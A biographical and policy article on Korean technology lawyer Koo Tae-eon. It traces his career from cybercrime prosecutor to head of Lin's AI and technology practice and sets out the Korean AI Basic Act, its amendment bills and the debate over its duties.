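# Koo Tae-eon: from cybercrime prosecutor to technology lawyer and commentator on Korean AI law

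## Legal training and work as a computer crime prosecutor

Koo Tae-eon (구태언) is a South Korean technology lawyer who worked on computer crime as a prosecutor before he advised technology companies. He leads the technology, media and telecommunications (TMT) team at Lin, a law firm in Seoul. His name comes up in Korean debates over the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 22 January 2026.

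English-language sources spell his name in several ways. The Best Lawyers entry *Taeeon Koo* lists him under telecommunications law and still gives his firm as TEK & LAW, which merged into Lin in 2019. The directory surveys lawyers about their peers. Global Media Inc.'s promotional country report *Tek & Law* (2018) quotes him as "Ted Koo".

### The bar examination and class 24

Koo entered the legal profession by a route that Korea has since closed. Candidates had to pass the national bar examination and then train for two years at the Judicial Research and Training Institute, a state school under the Supreme Court. Future judges, prosecutors and private lawyers trained there together in numbered yearly classes. Graduate law schools opened in 2009 and gradually replaced this route, but newspapers and law firms still print the class number beside a lawyer's name.

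Koo belongs to class 24 of the Institute, according to Asia Economy's *[Law Firm Now] Lin TMT Team "Providing Customized Close Solutions"*, a newspaper profile of his team. That class would have finished in about 1995, since it came two intakes before class 26. Barun Law's *金泰毅*, the firm's page on a former family court judge, and Legal 500's *Yoon & Yang LLC* each give 1997 as the Institute date for a member of class 26.

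The class number does not indicate a lawyer's age or when they started their first job. Those two members of class 26 had left university four years apart, and one served as an air force judge advocate from 1997 to 2000 before becoming a judge. Neither Asia Economy nor Best Lawyers gives Koo's university, his examination year or the dates he served as a prosecutor.

The class number shows seniority, which has mattered a great deal in the Korean prosecution. By custom, senior prosecutors often resigned when someone from their own class or a younger one became Prosecutor General. Kim Hugon, of class 25, rose to head the Seoul High Prosecutors' Office, as reported in Asia Economy's *[Invest&Law] Lee & Ko Recruits Former Seoul High Prosecutors' Chief Kim Hugon*. Koo is one class senior to Kim but had moved to the law firm Kim & Chang by 2006, so his number indicates his standing among lawyers,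 not any rank he reached as a prosecutor. Of the colleagues on Lin's team whose class numbers Asia Economy prints, only Park Eun-seok, a former deputy chief prosecutor from class 20, is his senior. The rest range from class 27 to class 36.

### The Computer Investigation Division

In its one sentence on Koo's years as a prosecutor, Asia Economy says that he specialised in cybercrime and worked in the Computer Investigation Division, which later became the Advanced Crime Investigation Division. The Seoul Central District Prosecutors' Office started the division in 2000, according to the February 2005 issue of Venture Digest, a magazine for Korean venture companies. The magazine described it as the only unit of its kind in the country, responsible for fighting cybercrime and protecting companies' core technology. On 1 February 2005 the prosecution enlarged the division and gave it the later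 name. Asia Economy does not date Koo's posting, but the division used the earlier name between 2000 and that reorganisation.

Translations of both names vary, so one unit can look like several. The law firm Shin & Kim says one of its lawyers served in the "1st High-Tech Crime Investigation Division" of the same office from 2008 to 2010. Asia Economy's *A Leading "Strategist" with Key Roles Across the Ministry of Justice*, an article about a former prosecutor named Kwon, uses the name "Computer Crime Investigation Division" for the older unit. The division did not take only veterans. After the Institute and a period as a military judicial officer, Kwon started out at the Seoul Central office and won a place in the division as a rookie.

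Korean prosecutors' offices could have specialist units because prosecutors at that time investigated crimes as well as prosecuting them, whereas in some countries the police investigate and then hand over the file. Under the Criminal Procedure Act then in force, a prosecutor who suspected an offence had a duty to investigate it, and police officers investigated under a prosecutor's direction. One office could therefore receive a company's complaint, ask a judge for a search warrant, seize the computers, question the suspect and bring the charge. The national headquarters, the Supreme Prosecutors' Office, also had a role in investigations. *About Prosecution*, published by that office, gives its main duty as directing and supervising prosecutors' offices across the country, "including their investigation".

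Prosecutors were still working this way in a network intrusion case from January 2020, long after Koo had left. The Cyber Investigation Division of the Seoul Eastern District Prosecutors' Office announced that it had arrested and indicted the heads of a software company and a marketing company, and had indicted two more people without detaining them. Lee reports in *210,000 PCs in Nationwide PC Bangs Hacked... Gang Manipulating Portal Search Terms* that the group had broken into 210,000 computers in internet cafés to manipulate search terms on a web portal, and had earned 400 million won in a year. Prosecutors charged them under the Information and Communications Network Act, which forbids unauthorised entry into a network.

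That arrangement ended soon afterwards, when reforms that took effect in 2021 gave the police more independence and limited the kinds of crime that prosecutors could investigate themselves. In June of that year, Baek reported in *Prosecutors to Restructure Cyber Investigation Unit* that the prosecution was handling fewer cybercrime investigations and planned to shift its cyber unit towards specialist analysis, including support for tracing hackers and cryptocurrency. The separation of investigation from prosecution has since gone further, with a new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency. In October 2026, 윤 (2026), in *[법조브리핑] 서울변호사회장, 중수청장과 변호사 경력채용 논의* reported that the agency's first head, Kim Ji-yong, would discuss hiring lawyers with the president of the Seoul Bar Association because the agency was short of staff.

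### Technology leaks as a national loss

In 2005, Venture Digest interviewed the division's head, chief prosecutor Lee Deuk-hong (이득홍). The interview hardly touched on hacking and focused on technology leaks, meaning the transfer of a company's designs or production methods to a competitor, often a foreign one. The magazine warned of international spy rings and described each leak as a loss of national wealth as well as a loss to the company. It presented the enlarged division as protection against both.

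The magazine printed a list of major cases, all from 2004:

- in May, an attempt to take advanced mobile phone manufacturing technology abroad
- in September, an attempt to take a semiconductor maker's wafer inspection technology abroad
- in October, a leak of an online game company's development work
- in November, a leak of the manufacturing technology for sixth-generation colour filters, a component of liquid crystal displays

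Three of the four cases concern factory technology, which helps explain why "computer" had become too narrow a name for the division. In such cases, the computer was mostly where the secret was stored and the thief left traces, and the theft hurt a manufacturer's lead over its competitors.

About two years before the interview, the industry association had set up a centre with the division for reporting leaks, but the magazine told Lee that the centre had not received a single report. The industry said that pursuing a case took too much time and money, even for a company that knew it had lost something. Venture Digest also suggested to Lee that Korean society might not regard a leak as a crime, and that inexperienced companies might give technology away without noticing. The lack of reports would also fit with leaks from small companies being rare, but a magazine serving those companies had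 little reason to raise that possibility. The magazine's language is better evidence of how the subject was discussed in 2005 than of how much technology Korea was losing.

Venture Digest does not link Koo to any of the four cases, and neither Asia Economy nor Best Lawyers names a case he prosecuted.

### What a trade-secret case required

For example, such a division might handle the case of an engineer who leaves a display manufacturer for a competitor and is suspected of taking the settings for a production line. The usual charge would fall under the Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act.

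The prosecutor must first show that the company's information was a trade secret, which means that it was not publicly known, had independent economic value and had an owner who worked to keep it secret. When Koo was a prosecutor, the statute required "considerable" effort. The prosecutor must then show that the engineer acquired the settings, used them or passed them to someone else. The offence also requires an aim of making an improper gain or harming the company, so an engineer who copied files to finish a report at home has not committed it.

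Digital forensics, the recovery and preservation of data from devices and networks for use as evidence, bears on each of these points. To assess secrecy, an examiner checks the company's server to see which accounts had permission to open the folder and who opened it. If half the staff could read the file, the company's claim to have guarded it looks weak. The engineer's office computer is the main source of evidence for the act of taking. Windows records the USB storage devices that users have plugged in, often with a serial number and a time, and files carry their own dates. If a drive with the right serial number turns up in the engineer's home, and the files on it date from the week before the resignation, the prosecutor can tie the copying to an object and a day. Deleting the files may not help the engineer much, since an ordinary hard disk keeps deleted data until something else overwrites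 it.

These traces lead to a machine or an account, but someone else may have known the password, so investigators compare the traces with evidence of where the suspect was, such as building entry records. Purpose is even harder to prove, and usually has to be inferred from messages to the new employer, the timing, or efforts to hide what happened. It would have mattered even more in the two 2004 cases that were only attempts, because prosecutors could not point to a competitor already using the technology.

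Two later cases show how such proof can fail or succeed. In Asia Economy's *Even a Single Incident Can Shake an Entire Organization*, the defence lawyer Kim Sangnam describes representing people accused of leaking technology from KARI, a state research institute. Kim showed that the materials were routinely accessible inside the institute, which undercut the claim that they were secret. He also showed that the staff had changed jobs under formal technology transfer agreements, which undercut the claim that they intended to leak anything. After about seven months the authorities dropped the case against everyone involved.

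In the other case, an executive with a grievance over unpaid wages deleted the company's computer files before resigning. The police refused a request for forensic analysis and closed the investigation, and the complainant appealed. Prosecutors in Seoul then had the evidence analysed, found that the suspect had lied and brought charges, as reported in May 2026 in Asia Economy's *Prosecution Indicts Executive Without Detention for Deleting Business Data Over Unpaid Wages*. Although the offence was different, the method of checking a suspect's statements against computer records would have been familiar in a trade-secret investigation.

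Forensic examiners have to find the data and also show that it is unchanged, because a defence lawyer can argue that investigators altered it. Even switching on a seized computer alters some of its files. As a standard precaution, examiners copy the whole disk bit by bit, without writing anything to the original, and work only on the copy. They also calculate a hash value for each disk, a short string of characters that changes if even one bit is different. Matching values show that the copy is faithful.

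When Koo left the prosecution, Korean courts were still working out what to require of digital evidence. In the Ilsimhoe case, an espionage prosecution that began in 2006, the trial and appeal courts disagreed about admitting such evidence. Chun, Park and Lee used the two judgments in *A Study of Digital Forensic Problems Based on Gruop 'il-sim' Adjudication* to work out what investigators must do in the field for courts to accept it. In December 2007, the Supreme Court ruled that a printout from a seized disk had to match the original data, and that the prosecution had to show that nobody had altered the data between the seizure and the printing. If investigators had worked from a copy, they had to show that the copy matched as well.

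The court also applied the hearsay rule, which covers documents used as evidence for their content. In the engineer's case, the rule would cover an email promising to bring the stolen settings to the new employer, but not the settings themselves, which are evidence because they are on the engineer's drive. The email's author had to confirm in court that it was genuine, and a suspect could decline to do so. The National Assembly did not change this until 2016, when it amended the Criminal Procedure Act to let prosecutors prove authorship by forensic means instead.

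The prosecution's central laboratory also came after Koo's time. The Supreme Prosecutors' Office's *NDFC (National Digital Forensic Center)* dates it to 2008. The searches themselves later came under scrutiny. Copying a whole disk captures private letters and photographs along with the file investigators want, and in December 2012 the National Human Rights Commission held a meeting on how investigators gathered digital evidence. *사이버 수사 및 디지털 증거수집 실태조사* (권, 노 and 곽, 2012), presented there, surveyed current practice, compared it with practice abroad and proposed reforms. The discussants included a judge, several lawyers and a specialist from Kim & Chang.

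## Private practice at Kim & Chang, Tech & Law and Lin

Since leaving the prosecution, Koo has worked at Kim & Chang, his own firm Tech & Law, and Lin. The main source for those years is the Asia Business Daily's April 2023 profile of his team, *Lin TMT Team "Providing Customized Close Solutions for Complex IT Technology"*. According to the profile, he handled information technology, intellectual property and digital forensic work at Kim & Chang from 2006, and founded Tech & Law in 2012. The profile does not include the names of any clients from Kim & Chang or Tech & Law.

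### Kim & Chang

Kim & Chang is South Korea's largest law firm. Its technology practice now advises Korean and multinational companies on regulation, transactions and disputes. Legal 500's *Leading Associates* lists former regulators, government officials, engineers and patent attorneys among the practice's staff. The practice may have been different when Koo joined.

Law firms use much the same digital forensic techniques as prosecutors, but they work for the company that owns the computers, often before any investigator arrives. Suppose an online shop discovers that someone has copied its member database. Its engineers want the site running again, but reinstalling a server may destroy the logs that record how the intruder got in. The lawyers therefore ask forensic examiners to copy the disks and logs first. The examiners then use the copies to try to establish which records left the network,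 whether the passwords were encrypted and how long the intruder had access. The company needs those answers to decide whom to notify and what to tell the police and the regulator.

A company also needs these records if its customers sue. In early 2008 a hacker broke into Auction, an online marketplace, and took the personal data of more than ten million members, many of whom claimed damages. The Supreme Court ruled for the company in February 2015, finding that it had taken the security measures that the rules required and that people could reasonably expect at the time. A company making that defence has to prove what security it had on the day of the intrusion, perhaps years earlier, so it depends on the records its lawyers saved in the first week. Asia Business Daily does not connect Koo with the Auction case.

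More companies needed this kind of advice while he was at the firm. The Personal Information Protection Act, which took effect in September 2011, extended data protection duties to almost every business and public body and required them to tell people when their data had leaked. Koo's reputation among other lawyers also dates from these years. Best Lawyers has listed him since 2008, four years before he founded Tech & Law.

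### Tech & Law

Tech & Law was a boutique, a small firm that specializes in one field. Asia Business Daily says it advised innovative companies in fintech, digital healthcare, e-commerce and e-sports, and calls part of its work "regulatory innovation consulting". *대륙아주·린, 'D&L' 시대 열어…10대 로펌 판도 바꾼다* (최, 2026) describes it more narrowly as a specialist in information technology and personal data.

A start-up in one of these fields often consulted a lawyer before it had a dispute or even a product, to find out whether its service would be lawful. Korean statutes could make that hard to answer, because many of them permit an activity only for a listed type of business. In 2014, for example, a start-up might have wanted to send migrant workers' wages abroad for less than the banks charged. The main difficulty was foreign exchange law, which reserved overseas remittance for banks, with few exceptions,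 so the company could commit an offence by providing the service it had promised its investors.

The company's lawyer could look for a structure that fitted the existing law, such as a partnership in which a bank made the transfer. If none worked commercially, the company could drop the plan or try to get the rule changed. From July 2017, the government let non-bank companies register to send small sums abroad. A start-up that had waited since 2014 would have needed enough funding to last three years. For such clients, legal advice overlapped with advice on how to approach ministries, which is presumably what the firm meant by regulatory innovation.

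### Lin's TMT team

Koo joined Lin in 2019, when Tech & Law merged into it. Former lawyers from Kim & Chang, Koo's old firm, had led the founding of Lin two years earlier. Lin has grown largely by absorbing specialists, according to 최. In 2025 it took in Daeji, a construction and real estate firm.

By April 2023 the TMT team under Koo had more than 30 legal experts, including former judges, prosecutors and in-house lawyers from technology companies and financial institutions. Asia Business Daily describes a fairly clear division of labour:

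- Jung Kyung-oh, formerly of a state research institute for information policy, and Jeon Eung-jun, an engineering graduate, handled data protection and breaches.
- Park Eun-seok, who had worked at the Financial Supervisory Service, and Kim Joo-eun, a former compliance officer at an internet bank, covered finance.
- Kim Cheol-soo, a former chief prosecutor, and Park Kyung-hee worked on virtual currency.
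- Im Hye-kyung and Yoo Chang-ha, both foreign-qualified, followed regulation abroad.

Twice a month the partners and junior lawyers met online to discuss new rules and developments in the industry.

The team's work included large personal data breaches, licences for MyData businesses, internal controls at virtual asset exchanges, non-fungible tokens for game companies and the rules on electric scooters. The newspaper credits this work to the team as a whole. It gives no clients, dates or outcomes, so the list is a reasonable guide to what the team did but little evidence of how well it did it. The only assessment of the team's standing comes from Koo, who calls it Korea's top legal team specialising in IT.

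### How a MyData licence works

A MyData company collects a customer's financial records from banks, card companies and insurers, with the customer's consent, and displays them in one app. Korean apps were already doing this before 2020, often by logging in with the customer's credentials and copying what appeared on the screen. From August 2020, an amendment to the Credit Information Use and Protection Act required new companies to have a licence from the Financial Services Commission. Existing operators had until early February 2021 to get one or stop.

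An applicant needed at least 500 million won in capital, secure computer systems, a sound business plan and suitable executives. Its major shareholders also had to pass a check on their finances and legal record. A lawyer preparing the application would trace how data moved through the product, draft the consent forms, check the security arrangements against the rules and investigate the shareholders.

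The last item could block an otherwise good application. Kakao Pay, a large mobile payment company, missed the February 2021 deadline because the Korean authorities could not confirm whether its Chinese shareholder, part of the Ant Group, had faced sanctions in China. Kakao Pay already had a working product and users, but it had to suspend some of its services while it waited.

Asia Business Daily says the team advised on using MyData licences as well as applying for them. From January 2022, licensed companies had to stop copying data from screens and collect it through standard connections to each institution, so companies that had built their apps on the old method had to rebuild part of them.

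Scooter companies had a different problem, which was that the rules kept changing. In December 2020 an amendment to the Road Traffic Act let people ride light electric scooters without a driving licence from the age of 13. In May 2021 another amendment restored the licence requirement and in effect raised the minimum age to 16. A rental company that had designed its sign-up process around the first rule had to redesign it within six months.

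### From TMT to AI, Platform and Technology

Lin expanded its TMT team into the AI, Platform and Technology (A.P.T.) group in 2025. Koo has overall charge (총괄) of the group, according to a June 2026 ZDNet Korea article, *"AI 규제 시장 열린다"…새 먹거리 찾는 로펌, TMT 조직 확대 속도전* (장, 2026). This is the most recent description of his post, and it does not give a partnership title. In 2023, the caption to the team's photograph called him "Tech Team Leader".

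The group has about 35 lawyers and other specialists, not many more than the team had in 2023, and Jung, Jeon, Im and Yoo appear in both line-ups. The change is more in how Lin organises and presents the work. 장 lists units for the AI industry, culture technology, mobility, personal data and information security, media platforms and digital forensics, a field Koo has worked in since he was a prosecutor. Lin's English-language publicity was slower to change. In October 2025, *Welcome to LIN LLC from Seoul* (Yang, 2025) still listed TMT among the firm's strengths and put its staff at more than 180 professionals.

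Other firms also reorganised. Bae, Kim & Lee upgraded its TMT team to a group in early 2026, and Yulchon gathered its specialists into one TMT centre. 장 attributes the expansion to the AI Basic Act and to the spread of AI beyond technology companies. Manufacturers, hospitals, retailers and schools now face questions that once concerned mainly broadcasters and telecommunications companies.

TMT lawyers used to spend much of their time on broadcasting licences and on investigations that had already begun. Under the AI Basic Act, companies also seek advice earlier, before launch. A lender planning to screen loan applicants with AI, for instance, would first ask whether the system counts as high-impact AI, the Act's category for systems that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. If it does, the lender has extra duties. The lawyers would then check where the applicants' data came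 from, how the system was secured and who would be responsible for a wrong decision. If the service also used generative AI to write to applicants, they would check whether the lender had to disclose this.

A lawyer cannot settle these points from the statute alone. One industry source told 장 that the legal assessment of an AI service can change with how it collects data, how the model works and how it informs users. This favours lawyers with a technical background, though the argument is also convenient for firms selling that expertise. The firms are also competing for former officials, because much of AI regulation lies in guidelines and how agencies enforce them.

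### The merger into D&L

Koo's group is about to become part of a much larger firm. On 29 April 2026 Lin signed a memorandum of understanding to merge with Daeryuk Aju, known in English as D&A, which is strong in litigation and in defending companies against regulators. Lin's managing partner, Lim Jin-seok, said the firm had to grow to overcome the limits of its size (Yang, 2026, *South Korean firms LIN LLC and D&A LLC to merge*). 최 reports that an earlier plan to merge Lin with LKB & Partners, a litigation firm, failed in 2023, and that later talks with Barun Law also failed.

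The two firms signed the merger contract on 9 November 2026 and chose the name D&L. Together they had 397 Korean-qualified lawyers on 31 October, which would make D&L the sixth-largest firm in the country by that count. Their combined revenue for 2025 was 143.7 billion won, the eighth-highest. Daeryuk Aju earned 102.7 billion of that and Lin 41 billion, but the plan gives each side half the votes in the partners' meeting and an equal part in governance. D&L aims for revenue of 200 billion won in 2027, about 39% more than the two firms earned in 2025.

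As of early December 2026, the merger is not yet complete. The firms first hoped to register it in October 2026. At the signing they still needed approval from the Ministry of Justice. 안 (2026) reports in *대륙아주·린 뭉친 ‘D&L’, 연말 출범…6위 로펌 도약* that they aimed to finish all the formalities by the end of the year. 최 gives a more exact timetable, with registration after mid-December and a formal launch in January 2027.

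The reports of the signing announce no position for Koo in D&L, and 최 mentions him only as the former head of Tech & Law. *법무법인 대륙아주·린, 9일 합병계약 체결* (안, 2026) lists his fields of AI, platforms and technology among the strengths that Lin brings, along with mergers and acquisitions, finance and intellectual property. His practice will make up a smaller share of the merged firm than of Lin. Its roughly 35 people are close to a fifth of the staff that Lin reported in 2025, but only about 7% of the 519 legal professionals that Yang expected the merged firm to have.

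### AI compliance as a business

The two firms were already selling AI services together before they signed the contract. On 28 October 2026 they agreed with Deloitte Anjin, the Korean arm of the accounting and consulting network Deloitte, to help companies comply with AI rules. According to *대륙아주·린, 딜로이트 안진과 ‘AI 컴플라이언스’ 업무혐약* (안, 2026), the three firms will assess how well a company governs its use of AI, advise it on Korean and foreign law, improve its internal controls and deal with risks to personal data, security and intellectual property. They also plan to adapt the service to each industry and to how heavily a company uses AI.

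The agreement also covers certification. The partners had recently launched a scheme called AICC, which examines companies' AI compliance and certifies those that meet its criteria. Daeryuk Aju already ran a similar scheme for the law on serious industrial accidents, and one of its officials described AICC as the AI counterpart. Lim said a certificate could become a new standard for earning the trust of customers and the market.

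The stricter the examiners are, the more trust the certification will deserve. The partners offer both to improve a company's controls and to certify them, so they could be judging their own work. 안 does not report the criteria or any government recognition of the scheme, and does not mention Koo, although the subject is clearly within his group's field.

Lin and Daeryuk Aju have competition in this market. Five days earlier, the law firm Shin & Kim had announced a joint AI governance business with Douzone Bizon, a business software company. 남 (2026) reports in *더존비즈온·법무법인 세종, AI 거버넌스 사업 공동 추진* that they plan to combine legal analysis with Douzone's AI and accounting systems and take clients from legal review through risk management. The AI Basic Act had been in force for nine months, and companies' duties under it had become a source of income for law firms, including the one where Koo leads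 the AI practice.

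## Startup advice, regulatory reform and the argument over AI law

On 9 December 2020 the Korea Startup Forum, an association of start-ups, launched a Legal Tech Industry Council. The council elected Koo and Lim Young-ik, the chief executive of Intellicon, as co-chairs. Legal tech is software for legal work, such as electronic signatures and case search. Kim's *Korea Startup Forum Launches 'Legal Tech Industry Council'* reports that 20 start-ups joined and about 30 people attended the launch by video. Kim calls Koo the chief executive of Tech & Law and counts that company among the 20, although the law firm of that name had merged into Lin the year before. The article does not explain this or give the length of the co-chairs' terms.

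The council had divisions for technology, public relations and "institutional improvement", which in Korean usage means getting rules changed. The members promised in their declaration to help lawyers, whom they called "the main actors of legal services", and their clients move to digital tools.

The start-ups had reason to be polite about lawyers. The Attorney-at-Law Act forbids non-lawyers to take payment for legal services or for finding clients for a lawyer. The Korean Bar Association, which represents the profession the start-ups were unsettling, also wrote the rules on lawyers' advertising. Five months after the launch, it changed those rules to keep lawyers off platforms such as LawTalk, where people look for a lawyer online. It later disciplined 123 lawyers for using LawTalk, but a Ministry of Justice committee cancelled the penalties in September 2023.

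Kim quotes Lim and the forum's chief executive, Choi Sung-jin, but not Koo. Asia Economy's 2023 profile of Koo's team quotes him only on the team's services. Neither article includes his views on regulating new industries or on AI law. The forum has taken clear positions on regulation, but a co-chair of one of its councils might not share all of them.

### Prior regulation and the sandbox

The forum and the Korea Venture Business Association have repeatedly called for a move from "positive" to "negative" regulation, according to KoreaTechDesk, an English-language news site on Korean start-ups. The change would let companies do anything the law does not forbid, instead of only what it lists.

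The argument for the change is that legislators write such lists around the businesses that exist at the time, so a new product can be unlawful even though nobody has judged it harmful. The company then has to wait for an amendment, as the remittance start-ups did until 2017, and established competitors have an incentive to prolong the wait. Negative regulation would put the burden on whoever wants a ban. It would not end prior regulation (rules that a product must meet before or while it is offered), because a prohibition also applies from the first day of sale.

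Supporters usually cite TADA, a ride service that started in 2018. It carried passengers in 11-seat rental vans, relying on an exception that let rental companies provide a driver along with a van of that size. Taxi drivers, many of whom had paid a high price for their licences, objected. Prosecutors charged the service's executives, and a Seoul court acquitted them in February 2020. The National Assembly narrowed the exception the following month, and TADA stopped the van service in April.

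The forum's leaders were still citing the case in September 2026. Financial News (2026) reports that one former chair said autonomous driving might have reached Korea sooner if TADA had succeeded. Another, Park Jae-uk, called for negative regulation. Park ran the company behind TADA and was one of the acquitted executives, so he knows the case well but is not neutral about it.

TADA is an imperfect example for this argument, because the court found that existing law already allowed the service and the Assembly then passed a new restriction. A legislature under the same pressure could just as easily add a prohibition to a negative list. ITIF's *From Fast Follower to Innovation Leader* (2025), a report by a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter technology regulation, describes another obstacle it calls shadow regulation. Financial authorities "guided" banks not to open real-name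 accounts for companies that wanted to trade cryptocurrency. The statute contained no such restriction, so rewriting it would not have helped those companies.

Since 2019 the government has also offered a regulatory sandbox, a temporary exemption that lets a company test a product existing rules would block. The company applies to a ministry, which can attach conditions such as a cap on customers or compulsory insurance. The exemption typically lasts two years, and the company can extend it once. During that time the ministry is supposed to decide whether to change the rule.

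In the regulatory sandbox's first four years, 860 new businesses received exemptions and attracted more than 10.5 trillion won in investment, according to government figures cited by the reporter Koo Chae-eun in *4 Years of Regulatory Sandbox Attracting 10.5 Trillion KRW Investment*. The figures suggest that the old rules were blocking products that investors wanted to fund, but they do not show how much of the money would have gone into other Korean companies anyway.

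When the exemption runs out, a company may have staff and customers but still no law that permits its business. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry reviewed the projects approved through its sandbox centre and urged the government to revise the underlying laws promptly where there were secure grounds for doing so, as Choi reports in *'Galapagos Regulation' Unique to Han... 184 Commercialization Cases Opened Through Sandbox*. The Korea Startup Forum goes further and wants a lasting right to operate for companies that have proved themselves in a test. That would protect their investors, but it would also make it harder for a ministry to act on a problem that appeared only once the service had grown.

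The same dispute shaped the AI Basic Act before it became law. At a National Assembly hearing in September 2024, Choi Kyung-jin of Gachon University, who heads the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Association, argued that AI innovation needed special legal exceptions. Asia Economy's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox* reports that other experts at the hearing stressed regulation, although the bills under discussion leaned towards promoting AI.

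### What the AI Basic Act requires

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, merging 19 bills from both main parties, according to Shin & Kim. It took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after promulgation. Much of the Act is about promoting AI. For instance, the science minister must draw up a plan for the AI industry every three years, and the state can fund research and technical standards. The dispute is mostly about the duties the Act places on companies.

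Those duties apply to companies that develop AI and to companies that build another firm's AI into their own products. 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a column by a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, gives the example of an online shop that connects an outside language model to its customer service chatbot. A company does not become an AI business merely because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents.

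A start-up that sells software for ranking job applicants must check before launch whether the software is high-impact AI. The fields listed in the Act include hiring, lending and health care. If the start-up cannot tell, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for an official answer. If the software is high-impact, the start-up needs a risk management plan, a way to explain the software's results as far as technically possible, measures to protect users, human supervision and records of all this.

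The start-up must also tell users in advance that the product runs on AI. If it adds a generative feature that writes letters to applicants, it must label the output. Realistic artificial sound, images and video need a clearer notice. A label can be visible to people or readable only by machines. Exceptions apply where the use of AI is already obvious or the output stays inside the company.

A company that fails to give advance notice faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about 21,700 US dollars. If the start-up neglected human supervision, by contrast, it would normally get an order first and a fine only if it ignored the order. The Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes reports that officials can also demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to correct or suspend a service. The ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

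English-language accounts sometimes make the Act sound stricter than it is. Digitimes lists impact assessments among the things companies must do, and Cindy (2026), writing for KoreaTechDesk, says that the law mandates risk assessments for high-impact systems. Risk management is compulsory, but according to *TMT 2025* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a company only "should endeavour" to assess how its system affects people's basic rights. This softer wording reduces both the burden on companies and the protection for everyone else.

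### The July amendments and the bills that followed

An amended Act and decree have been in force since 21 July 2026. The changes 이 describes are promotional and aim to get public bodies to adopt more AI. They include a scheme that confirms AI products for public procurement. This scheme is separate from the ministry's answer on whether a system is high-impact.

Lawmakers were already proposing further changes. Between 22 June and 3 August they introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. By 7 August seven were before the science committee and two were open for public comment. Among them:

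- Kim Woo-young's bill would remove the labelling duty where AI only helps with simple editing, such as colour correction.
- Ahn Cheol-soo's would have developers add machine-readable labels and service companies add labels that people can see.
- Lee Hoon-ki's would state that companies may train AI on data that is not personal.
- Kim Hyun's would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.
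- Kim Sung-won's would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety.
- Jeon Jong-deok's would extend the high-impact category to AI that shapes decisions about workers after they are hired.

Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups that the state must protect from AI harms, and one from Chae Hyun-il would require security reviews before public bodies use AI. The bills on labels and training data would make things easier for companies, while most of the others would add duties.

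Four of these sponsors, Kim Woo-young, Ahn, Lee and Kim Sung-won, also appear in Shin & Kim's list of lawmakers whose bills went into the original Act. Two belong to the Democratic Party and two to the People Power Party. All four were trying to change the Act within seven months of its taking effect. An Assembly official said this was natural for a new law, because its gaps show up in use.

### Critics of the duties

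Within months of the Act's passage, companies were complaining that it was a regulatory law rather than a promotional one. Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"... 65 Experts Unite* reported that 65 experts formed a committee in early 2025 to study amendments to the Act's scope, duties and penalties.

Kim and Omaar (2025) make the most developed case in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a second ITIF report. They praise the Act's parts on data, industrial clusters and training, and say other countries could copy them. But they object that the regulatory part misjudges where the risk lies. They argue that the definition of AI is too broad, and that the compute threshold for powerful models, the labels and the high-impact designation are "process-centred" duties, which a company can meet by producing documents, whether or not its product treats people well. On this view, the Act costs companies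 money and does little for the public.

Companies in particular worry that the high-impact category is vague. *AI기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (전, 2025), published by a free-market institute in Seoul, reports that they fear officials will apply it widely. An AI developer often cannot foresee how customers will use a general-purpose product. For example, the same document-sorting software might sort invoices for one customer and job applications for another.

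The government replies that a developer in doubt can ask the ministry. That helps a company with one product and one clear use, but it helps less if customers keep finding new uses, since each might need a new answer.

### Demands for stronger protection

People who want more protection think the same list of high-impact fields is too short. Jeon's bill is the clearest example. The Act covers AI used in hiring, but companies now also use AI to place staff, allocate tasks and manage performance. According to 안, the bill responds to fears about excessive control at work and job security. A delivery rider may depend more on an app's daily decisions about how much work to offer than on the initial decision to let them join.

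The bill might cover fewer employers than it seems to. If, as 이 explains, using AI for internal work does not by itself make a company an AI business, an employer that buys scheduling software may have no duties under the Act. Those duties would fall on the vendor, who has never met the workers. Widening the category would still require the vendor to manage risks and keep records, but the person who sets the rota could remain outside the law.

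In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, published by a state institute for health and social policy, 양 (2025) argues that the Korean Act combines Europe's emphasis on basic rights with the American emphasis on industry, but leans towards industry. This concern is almost the opposite of the companies' complaint, but both can be right, because a law can require a good deal of paperwork and still give individuals little protection.

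### Legislating early

The government chose to pass a general law while the technology was still changing, leave much of the detail to decrees and guidelines, and correct the law later. Jung Woo-joo, a start-up chief executive who sits on the presidential AI committee, told KoreaTechDesk that the hardest trade-off was "finding the 'Golden Hour' between ensuring safety and not stifling innovation". Jung said the central question in drafting was when and where regulation should apply.

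The best argument for legislating early is that ministries would otherwise have kept writing their own rules for medicine, finance and employment, and a company selling to all three would have had to reconcile them. In November 2026 Ha Jung-woo, the full-time vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, promised a common direction, centred on the Act, for ministries to follow when they make or amend laws. 조 (2026) reports in *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* that the aim is to let companies predict the rules and help the public feel secure. 전 found that companies welcomed a legal standard because it reduced uncertainty about policy, though they worried about its scope.

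Ha's promise, made more than nine months after the Act took effect, also acknowledged that the ministries' laws still needed aligning. Hwang Jeong-ah, a Democratic Party lawmaker who had sponsored one of the 19 original bills, already had doubts about the pace shortly before the Act took effect. Hwang warned at a discussion then that "hasty regulations can rather hinder growth", according to Venture Square's *Startup Alliance Holds Discussion on 'AI Era, Asking the Path'*.

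### Whether unclear duties deter small developers

The Act could plausibly hurt small companies more than large ones, because working out whether a product is high-impact costs a five-person firm roughly as much as a firm of 5,000. The large firm has a legal department or can buy one of the compliance services that Lin and its competitors now sell, but the small one may drop the feature instead.

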